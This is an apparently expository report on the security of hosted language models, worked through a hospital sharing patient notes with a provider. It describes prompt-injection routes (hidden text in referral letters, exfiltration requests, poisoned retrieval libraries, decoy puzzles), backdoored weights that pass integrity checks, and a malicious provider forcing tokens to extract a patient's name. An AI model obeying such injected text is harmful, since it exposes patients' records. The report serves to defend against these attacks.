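A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of language models sold as services, points out that current models have no mechanism to enforce the boundary between the two. If a document contains an instruction to the model, the model may obey it. This is called *prompt injection*.

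When two models collaborate, an injected instruction can enter at more points and spread further. A referral letter might contain white-on-white text asking for the patient's full name and address to be included in every question. The small model reads the letter and adds those details to the question it writes for the large model. In the other direction, a malicious provider could end a sound medical reply with a request for "the complete admission note, for verification". The small model has that note in its input and might well include it in its next message.

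Zhou and colleagues cite a benchmark in which injected instructions succeeded in 24 per cent of cases against a GPT-4 agent that could use tools. Newer models should resist better, but an attacker can keep trying. If ten independent attempts each had a 24 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time.

Document collections are also vulnerable. In another attack that the review describes, adding five malicious texts per question to a collection of millions of documents produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. In a retrieval scheme, anyone who can add pages to the hospital's library of guidelines could influence the large model's advice.

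Injected text can also waste money without changing the answer. Zhou and colleagues report an attack that hides decoy puzzles in retrieved pages. Reasoning models worked on the puzzles before answering, which made them up to 18 times slower on one set of questions and up to 46 times slower on another. The hospital would pay for the extra tokens, and an accuracy test would not detect the attack.

Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents is a weak defence, because the warning is just more text in the sequence. It is safer to limit what the model could do if it followed such an instruction. The hospital could have one copy of the small model, without access to the notes, read the provider's reply and fill in a fixed form with fields for drug, dose and reason. A second copy, which has the notes but does not receive the raw reply, would then write the answer from the form. The "reason"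 field could still contain an instruction, so it should be short, and the gatekeeper should check every outgoing message, whatever prompted it.

### Code written by the large model

In Minions, the hospital runs a program written by the large model. Blocking the program's network access prevents it from sending the record out directly, but two problems remain.

One problem is that the program's results go to the provider anyway. A malicious program could write a patient's address into a field meant for a page number, so the gatekeeper has to check every field, including those that should contain only numbers.

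The other risk is omission. A program that skips the page listing a penicillin allergy needs no network access and leaves no malicious text to find. The small model reports accurately on every page it received, and the large model recommends penicillin, which could kill the patient even though both models worked as agreed. The hospital can prevent this by splitting the record with its own fixed program and accepting only a chunk size and a list of questions from the provider. It should also confirm that the chunks together contain the whole record. This removes some of the flexibility that free-form code gives Minions, and nobody has measured how much it would reduce accuracy.

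Model files can contain code too. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a large public repository, that found 91 models and 9 dataset scripts which ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. A hospital that receives an emulator, or a provider that receives an adapter, should accept only file formats that store numbers and nothing else.

### When the provider runs a different model

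A provider that charges for its best model can save money by answering with a cheaper one, or with the same model at lower numerical precision. Zhou and colleagues define *service integrity* by two conditions. In slightly altered notation, for every request x,

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ tolerance

c(x) = π(τ(x))

M* is the model in the contract, S is whatever actually answers, and D measures the distance between the distributions of their complete outputs. The tolerance allows for small differences when the same model runs on different chips or in different batches. In the second condition, c is the amount billed, τ is the number of tokens actually used, and π is the published price.

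Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who sees only individual answers can't detect a breach of either condition. Billing is especially hard to check for reasoning models, whose hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one.

Hosted models often behave differently from the published versions. In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave outputs whose distribution differed from that of Meta's published weights. Lower precision or faulty software would produce the same result as deliberate cheating, so this doesn't show that a third of the services were dishonest. But a hospital that had tuned its scheme on the published model and then used any of those 11 services would have been relying on a model that behaved differently.

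### The Moonshot allegation

The most serious public allegation of substitution comes from Anthropic, which claimed in a September 2026 report that the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from 5,380 fraudulent accounts over one ten-day period. That is about six requests per account per day, too few for any single account to stand out. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training.

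If this is true, the scheme broke both output integrity and confidentiality, because customers got answers from a model they hadn't chosen and their data reached a company they had no contract with. The data described in the report includes one user's surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and another's live passwords. If a hospital's provider had done this, patients' details would have gone to an outside company, where an analyst might have read them.

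A quality test probably wouldn't have detected the problem, because most of the requests went to Opus, one of Anthropic's stronger models, and the answers may have been better than Kimi's own.

Anthropic makes a similar allegation against DeepSeek. It says DeepSeek searched requests for text that identified certain programming tools, and forwarded some of the requests that contained it. An auditor who sent questions without that text would have reached DeepSeek's real model and found nothing wrong. A hospital should therefore send its test questions through the same software, with the same instructions and from the same account as its ordinary traffic.

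NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had already rejected American claims that Moonshot distilled US models to build Kimi K3, according to CSET's summary of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. That statement predates the September report and concerns distillation, so it doesn't address the claim that Moonshot served Claude to Kimi users. China has since begun investigating both companies over the routing, according to a report by The Information cited in NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*.

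The allegation is unproven, and Anthropic competes with both companies. Anthropic could observe the requests that reached it, but it acknowledges that it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers. Still, the account is specific, and the reported investigations suggest that the Chinese authorities don't regard it as obviously false.

### Comparing outputs

A customer can test for substitution alone by comparing the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao and colleagues use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Let x and x′ be two answers from the service, y and y′ two from the trusted copy, and k a score for how similar two texts are. Then

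MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sources are the same model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose the only possible answers are "naloxone" and "glucose", and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy answers "naloxone" 90 per cent of the time and the service 70 per cent. The average of k is 0.58 for two answers from the service, 0.82 for two from the copy and 0.66 for one from each, so MMD² is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

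With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting the distortions that Gao and colleagues tried. It is much weaker against a provider that cheats only occasionally. If the service in the example used the cheaper model for one request in ten, it would answer "naloxone" 88 per cent of the time, and MMD² would fall to 0.0008, so the auditor would need roughly 100 times as many samples.

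This agrees with the main finding of the 2025 audit study by Cai and colleagues, as Zhou and colleagues summarise it. Text-based tests need many queries. Probability-based tests should be more sensitive, but small numerical differences between honest runs confound them.

The hospital also has no trusted copy of a closed model. It can compare the service's answers only with earlier answers from the same service, which would reveal a change of model but not a cheaper model used from the start. A tool called LLMmap, which distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy from eight exchanges, is a partial substitute for a trusted copy. But it relies on crafted questions that a dishonest provider could learn to recognise, and it might not detect a lower-precision copy of the right model, which would probably give much the same replies.

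With edge-side fusion, the hospital can check consistency more strictly by recording the logit fingerprint of the large model's output matrix in the first week and confirming that later distributions still match it. This check would immediately detect a replacement model with a different output matrix, but not one that kept the matrix and degraded the other layers. It requires the full distribution, so the hospital can't use it if the provider sends only its top 100 probabilities to prevent copying.

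### Fingerprints of the computation

A provider that cooperates can supply stronger evidence. One method, TOPLOC, works on activations:

1. While the large model writes, the provider's software records which numbers in its activations are largest and what their values are, and compresses this into a short fingerprint.
2. The provider sends the fingerprint with the answer.
3. A verifier with the same weights runs the prompt and the answer through the model and computes the activations again.
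4. The verifier compares the two sets of large values. Small differences are normal, while a different model, prompt or precision changes too much to pass.

The verifier can process the whole text in one pass because every token is already known, so checking the text takes much less computing time than generating it. But the verifier needs the model's weights. The hospital therefore can't verify the output of a closed model, and a provider that verifies its own output proves nothing to anyone else. The hospital and the provider would have to agree on an auditor to whom the provider is willing to show the model.

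Collaborative decoding suits such an auditor because the large model never receives the patient's notes. The auditor can recompute every p_L the provider should have sent and compare it with the hospital's log. The provider should sign each distribution before sending it. Otherwise, it could later claim that the hospital had altered the log.

Auditing a random 1 per cent of sessions would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that cheated in 300 sessions, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching one that cheated once, for one patient on one rare drug. Random audits are therefore a good deterrent against saving money with a cheaper model, but a poor one against targeted sabotage. To catch sabotage, the hospital should audit the sessions in which the provider's contribution changed a drug or a dose.

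### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the hospital that a computation was done correctly without revealing the weights:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a short code that fixes them without disclosing them.
2. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to the hospital's input, give the stated output.
3. The hospital checks the proof against the commitment and the input it sent.

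This removes the need for an auditor, but it is slow. Zhou and colleagues report that the zkLLM system takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a proof would take about 80 minutes for a 72-billion-parameter model and almost ten hours for a 500-billion-parameter one. A clinician could not wait that long, though the hospital might demand a proof afterwards for a disputed answer.

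The proof also does not show that the committed weights belong to the model the provider advertised. A provider could commit to a cheaper model and still give a valid proof for every answer. The hospital should ask for the same commitment that other customers receive, and run its accuracy tests on answers that come with proofs.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, and the hospital can compare this with an approved version before it sends anything. Zhou and colleagues report that running in this protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips adds a performance overhead of less than 7 per cent for most language-model requests, and that the overhead approaches zero for larger models. No other method described here has low enough overhead to use on every answer.

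The hospital has to trust the chip's maker and assume there are no known attacks on the hardware. An attestation also covers only what it lists. If it lists the program that runs the model but omits the model's weights, the provider can swap the weights and still pass the check.

| Method | Who must take part | Cost | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Hospital alone, but with a trusted copy | About ten samples per prompt, far more if cheating is rare | Which model answered a particular patient |
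| Activation fingerprints | Provider, and an auditor with the weights | One extra pass for each session checked | Anything about sessions that nobody checks |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Provider | Up to 15 minutes at 13 billion parameters | That the committed model is the advertised one |
| Hardware attestation | Provider and chip maker | Usually under 7 per cent | Anything the signed statement omits, or that the hardware is sound |

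The provider has to agree to every method in the table except comparing outputs. In Zhou and colleagues' review, a customer acting alone cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. A hospital has the most influence over the provider's decision before signing the contract.

### A verified answer can be wrong

All these methods check only that the agreed model processed the agreed input. The check would still pass if the input included a poisoned guideline or if the program had dropped the page about the allergy. It would also pass if the model had a backdoor from training, since the committed weights would include the backdoor.

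Most wrong answers will come from ordinary model errors. The Qwen pair in the DecodeLeak tests got about 40 per cent of the medical questions wrong with nobody interfering, and a perfect proof that the models had run as specified would have certified those answers too. A correct answer can also fail such a check, as it would have for a Kimi user who received a correct answer from Claude.

The hospital therefore needs to test accuracy separately, using cases whose answers its clinicians have already settled, and it should run the integrity checks on the same cases. If a wrong answer passes the integrity checks, the hospital should examine the models and their inputs. If a correct answer fails them, it should call the provider, because the next patient's notes may be sent somewhere other than intended.

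## Choosing protections and working one case through

Most of the defences described so far protect only one carrier. Trusted execution environments, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation can protect several, because they hide data while the provider's machines compute on it. All three need the provider's cooperation.

### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment* is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a way to separate roles, so that one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. If the provider runs its large model in one, the hospital could send tokens, activations or even a whole note, and the provider's staff should see only encrypted data.

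The hospital first needs evidence of what is running inside, which attestation supplies as follows:

1. The provider starts a virtual machine in protected mode. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. It also computes a *measurement*, a short code that changes if the loaded software changes.
2. The hospital sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't replay an old reply.
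3. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and a public key created inside the virtual machine. The graphics card signs a separate report.
4. The hospital checks that both signatures lead back to the chip makers and that the measurement matches a version it has approved.
5. The hospital encrypts its data so that only the software inside the virtual machine can decrypt them.

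A matching measurement gives little assurance if nobody outside the provider has inspected the software. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has handled language-model requests from Apple devices since 2024, has a public log of its server software. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple also designed the servers to keep nothing after they answer. The hospital can't run another company's closed model on Private Cloud Compute, but it could ask its provider for a similar log.

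Confidential computing causes little slowdown if engineers configure the system well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 per cent of its speed on four graphics cards and about 3 per cent on eight. Standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent in some configurations, mainly because every instruction to the graphics card passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. Grouping the instructions removes most of that overhead. Training on eight cards lost 10 to 13 per cent.

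Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

### Attacks on the memory

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the server processors that most of these services use, and they presented it at a security conference the following year (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The attacker places a small device called an interposer between the memory modules and their slots and records the encrypted data passing through. The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under 1,000 dollars and reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside research.

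The attack works because the encryption is deterministic. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext while the key is unchanged. Suppose a program keeps one secret bit at a certain address, and the ciphertext there is "a91f" for 0 and "37c2" for 1. An attacker who has learned which ciphertext stands for which value can read the bit without breaking the encryption. Intel's older technology for PCs resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Fixing the server chips would require new hardware.

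Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, work only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics cards, which relies on the processor's attestation.

The chip makers don't plan to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. That position is defensible for a customer worried about hackers or other tenants, but it is a poor fit for the hospital because its main adversary owns the building where the machine is kept.

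*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies attestations on Intel's current technology. With such a key from one machine, a malicious provider could sign a valid attestation for software running on another, unprotected machine. The provider may therefore not need to attack the machine that handles the hospital's notes. The same paper describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from an older generation of AMD processors.

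*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation other than the chip maker should also vouch for the machine. For the hospital, an independent data centre could do this by housing the provider's servers, publishing a list of their identities and keeping the provider's staff away from the memory slots. The hospital would reject attestations from any machine not on the list. If the hospital hosted the servers itself, it could extract the provider's weights with the same 1,000-dollar kit.

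A trusted execution environment is still worth having. A curious employee who could otherwise read the hospital's notes in an ordinary log would need physical access, equipment and a deliberate plan.

### Homomorphic encryption

*Homomorphic encryption* lets the provider compute on numbers it can't read. The hospital encrypts its input and keeps the key. The provider adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result, which the hospital decrypts.

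Language models also use functions such as softmax, which need more than addition and multiplication. The provider replaces each with a polynomial that is accurate over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.63, close to the true 1.65, but at x = 3 it gives 8.5 instead of 20.1. Real systems use better polynomials, but an unusual note could still push a value outside the expected range and spoil the answer. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) set their ranges using sample text and acknowledge that this can't guarantee every input will stay within them.

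In this design, the provider sees the length of the input and the running time, but not the text or any activation. The hospital sees the result. The design assumes an honest-but-curious provider and does not protect the weights, which stay on the provider's server anyway.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens on one graphics card. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest time so far for a model of this size, 21.6 seconds for 128 private tokens on eight cards. Both times cover only reading the prompt, not generating an answer. *Cachemir* (2026) describes encrypted text generation, also with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

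### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits each number into shares, one for each party. The number 3 might be split into 10 and −7. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages.

Suppose they want to multiply x = 3 by y = 4 without revealing either. A helper has given them shares of two random numbers, a = 5 and b = 2, and of their product, 10. The parties reveal x − a = −2 and y − b = 2, which say nothing about x and y to anyone who doesn't know a and b. They then compute shares of

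ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 10 − 4 + 10 − 4 = 12

A large model needs billions of multiplications for every token, and functions such as softmax need many rounds of messages. In some designs the hospital and the provider hold the shares, while in others two or three separate servers hold them. The protection in the second kind fails if the servers collude, so the hospital should find out who owns each one.

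Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation or both. The largest conventional model anyone has run with full protection has 13 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Comparable systems from 2025 and 2026 reached at most 7 or 8 billion. One project reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation.

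Das and colleagues also project the cost of a 70-billion-parameter model from each system's published results:

| Method | Published time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with keys prepared by a helper | 23–38 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| Three servers | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| Encryption and multi-party computation combined | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours |
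| Homomorphic encryption, 32 queries at once | 52 seconds | About 7.6 minutes |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query | About 28 minutes | About 4 hours |

The rows reflect different hardware and assumptions, and Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair among all the systems. The top row also leaves out about 1.4 terabytes of keys that the servers need in advance. Even at two minutes per token, a 256-token answer would take more than eight hours.

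The models that these methods can handle are also too small to be much use to the hospital. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so it would be cheaper and more private to buy a bigger graphics card and run the model locally than to run it encrypted elsewhere.

Multi-party computation may be more practical if the parties in collaborative decoding use it only to average their two distributions and find the highest value. Seo and colleagues combine the predictions of separately owned models in this way, though they also protect the models themselves. The hospital would no longer see the large model's probabilities, which would stop the rank attack. But both parties would still learn the chosen token, so the provider would learn as much about the patient as it does in edge-side fusion.

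### What hidden computation leaves open

All of these methods hide the input, but the hospital still receives an answer that it can read and store. If the hospital decrypts full logits, it can recover the large model's output matrix, as it could without encryption. Xie and colleagues used logits to copy an adapter from a protocol that ran on encrypted data. Encryption can even make copying easier, because the provider can't inspect requests for signs of copying.

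Hiding the computation doesn't make a poisoned model safe, because the encrypted computation reproduces any backdoor in the weights. Ordinary homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove that the provider used the agreed weights. Proving this requires attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

### When a carrier counts as personal data

If the hospital is in the European Union, its choice also depends on what legally counts as personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person and sets stricter conditions for health data.

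The EU Court of Justice ruled on coded text in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and gave the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list that linked codes to people. The court held that such data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people. The data were still personal data for the agency, which kept the list, and it should have told people about the recipient when it collected their comments.

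A hospital that replaces names with placeholders is in much the same position as the agency. The text it sends is personal data for the hospital, so it needs a legal basis for sending it and should name the provider in its notice to patients. Whether the text is also personal data for the provider depends on whether the provider could realistically identify the patient. A rare diagnosis, an unusual job and an admission date may be enough to do so, which means the result of an identification test is also legal evidence.

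The judgment's reasoning should also apply to activations and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens or texts), although the judgment was not about them. If the provider can reconstruct most of a note from its activations, the activations are personal data whenever the note is. A lawyer who is told that the hospital sends "only vectors" should ask for the inversion results.

For adapters, the best guide is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators. The Board says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it, or obtain such data by querying it, using any means reasonably likely to be used. The opinion covers AI models in general, and an adapter is a set of weights trained on patients'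 notes, so it probably has to meet the same standard. The Board expects developers to test their models against attacks that include membership inference and reconstruction.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the recipient's point of view into the GDPR's definition of personal data, and the EU's privacy regulators objected. The hospital should check the current wording before it relies on that point of view.

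The safest contract would treat every carrier as personal data. The provider then acts as a processor, which may use the data only on the hospital's instructions. If the provider also wants to use a returned adapter to improve its service for other customers, it is pursuing its own purposes and needs its own legal basis, which is hard to obtain for health data. A hospital that wants a simple contract should rule out that reuse.

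### One hospital, three schemes

Suppose the hospital wants help with 20 difficult cases a day and assumes an honest-but-curious provider. It is considering sending rewritten questions, decoding jointly with edge-side fusion, or training an adapter on an emulator.

| | Sanitised text | Collaborative decoding | Adapter trained on an emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital sends | Rewritten questions | A public question and every chosen token | The trained adapter, then questions through some other scheme |
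| Provider sends | Finished text | Its 100 highest probabilities at each step | Adapter layers and the emulator, then answers |
| Adversary assumed | A provider that stores requests and links them | The same, with a trained inversion attack | A provider that attaches the adapter to the full model and tests suspected notes |
| Leakage test | Match 3,000 outgoing messages to 10,000 invented patients | The same test on whole answers, with the right notes and with another patient's | Canary audit, with 500 planted and 10,000 unused canaries |
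| Pass mark | No correct match | No correct match and no whole identifier in any answer | At most 3 planted canaries flagged when 10 unused ones are |
| Exposure of the large model | 7,300 question-and-answer pairs a year | The same number of answers, with 100 probabilities per token | Exact copies of some layers, permanently |
| Integrity test | Cases with settled answers, sent from the usual account | Log of drugs and doses on which the small model was overruled, and recomputation by an auditor | Acceptance test of the adapter, and settled cases sent to the tuned model |
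| Remaining risk | Rare details identify a patient, or the advice is wrong | The answer reveals the diagnosis, or the provider forces a dose | The adapter reveals a patient's records after the hospital has lost control of it |
| Contract terms | No linking or re-identification, and no training on requests | Fixed model version, signed probabilities and access for an auditor | Adapter used only for this hospital, and limits on training or copying the emulator |

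If an attack fails on all 3,000 independent messages, its true success rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, by the same rule as in the test of activations. The hospital sends 7,300 messages a year, so up to seven patients a year could still be identified. If the hospital considers that too many, it needs a longer test. Random guessing among 10,000 candidates would produce an average of 0.3 correct matches in this test, so even one match deserves investigation.

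The pass mark for the adapter assumes differentially private training with ε = 1 per patient, which limits the attack to 1.4 of the 500 planted canaries on average. The attack would succeed on four or more by chance only about 5 per cent of the time. The hospital can run this audit only on the emulator, but the provider can attach the adapter to the full model, where an attack might reveal more. To check this without putting real patients at risk, the hospital could train a second adapter entirely on invented notes and let an auditor attack it on the full model.

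Collaborative decoding needs an extra precaution, because a gatekeeper may detect a name only after the program has sent the first part of it. The hospital should replace identifiers with placeholders before the small model reads the notes, and restore the identifiers after the answer is complete.

Most of the published rates don't transfer to this hospital. PAPILLON's 24.9 per cent leakage comes from people's chat requests, and the 59 per cent evidence recall for the Llama pair comes from exam questions. The gap of 0.7 to 4.2 points between the tuned emulator and the full model comes from a small model answering science questions. Results that follow from a formula do transfer. These include the limit on how far false probabilities can overturn a token and the bound that ε puts on membership inference.

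On these assumptions, sanitised text is the best place to start. Checking 20 messages a day at half a minute each would take a member of staff ten minutes. The provider reveals no probabilities or weights, and the hospital can stop at any time. A trusted execution environment would add a second layer of protection at little cost.

The scheme must also give better answers than the hospital's small model alone on cases that the hospital's clinicians have settled. It could well fail this test, because the large model seems to help most when it is given the real details. If it fails, the hospital would test collaborative decoding next. The adapter comes last because the hospital would still have to send every question about a patient to the tuned model.

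### Terms that any contract should include

The law won't fill many gaps in the contract. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that covers service integrity from the customer's side. Whichever scheme it chooses, the hospital should therefore ask the provider to:

- name the model version, the permitted approximations and every company that may handle a request, and announce changes in advance
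- refuse openly if it suspects copying, and never alter an answer silently
- delete requests, logs and cached attention states by a fixed deadline
- report security incidents, including attacks on the processors it uses
- supply attestations from a published list of machines, if it offers a trusted execution environment
- give an independent auditor access to the model, under confidentiality.

The provider will want terms too, such as a cap on usage and a ban on training other models with its answers.

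Some of these promises are easier to check than others. An auditor can recompute a signed distribution, but nobody can prove that a provider has deleted every copy of a log or that a hospital has deleted an emulator. If a breach would be serious and undetectable, the party at risk should avoid sending the material, because a penalty clause works only if someone discovers the breach.

### If the provider is malicious

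Collaborative decoding is much less attractive if the provider is malicious. With a weight of 0.3, the provider can force any token that the small model rates less than 43 points below its first choice. Over several steps where the small model is uncertain, it might force the words "The patient's name is". The small model has the notes in its input and would probably continue with the name, which the program would send to the provider token by token. DecodeLeak tested only a provider that follows the protocol, so its results don't cover this attack. Placeholders would protect the name, but the provider could use the same method to ask about a diagnosis or an HIV test.

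Lowering the large model's weight, or rejecting tokens to which the small model assigns a very low probability, would limit this attack but also make the large model less useful to the hospital.

Sanitised text is safer, because the provider can only send a reply. The reply could contain false advice or a request for more details, but a clinician can check the answer before using it, and staff read every outgoing message. The hospital should also run the reply through a copy of the small model that has no access to the notes.

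The adapter's privacy guarantee still holds under the changed assumption, even if the provider prepared the emulator to memorise records, because the hospital runs the differentially private training itself. Output integrity is much less protected, because the provider alone runs the finished model and could ignore the adapter or add a backdoor. Attestation would help only if the hospital also trusted whoever controls physical access to the machine.

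A hospital that seriously suspects its provider of malice should change providers. Assuming malice is still a useful way to test how much damage a single dishonest employee or an intruder could do.

### A thousand questions a day

At 1,000 questions a day, sanitised text is no longer the obvious choice. Checking every outgoing message would take more than eight hours a day, a full-time job that few people could do attentively. An identification rate of 0.1 per cent would expose up to 365 patients a year instead of seven. To get back to seven, the hospital would have to show that the rate is below 0.002 per cent, which takes about 150,000 test messages without a match.

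The provider's exposure also grows. If it sent full distributions in collaborative decoding, the hospital would have enough data to work out the large model's width in less than an hour. Sending only the top 100 probabilities prevents that, but the hospital would still collect about 93 million tokens of training material a year.

At this volume, the hospital may do better to pay the provider for a model it can run itself. That could be a licensed emulator, which the hospital would tune on its own records and never return, or a student model distilled with permission. An emulator with a quarter of the layers of a 72-billion-parameter model would take up roughly 36 gigabytes, so the hospital would need a larger graphics card. Questions about patients would then stay in the building, so the number of questions would no longer affect privacy.

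The provider would bear most of the remaining risk, since it couldn't recall the weights, and would presumably charge for that. The hospital would still need to test the model for backdoors before using it. It would also need to measure how much less accurate the model was than the full one, and the provider could help by running the same invented cases on both.
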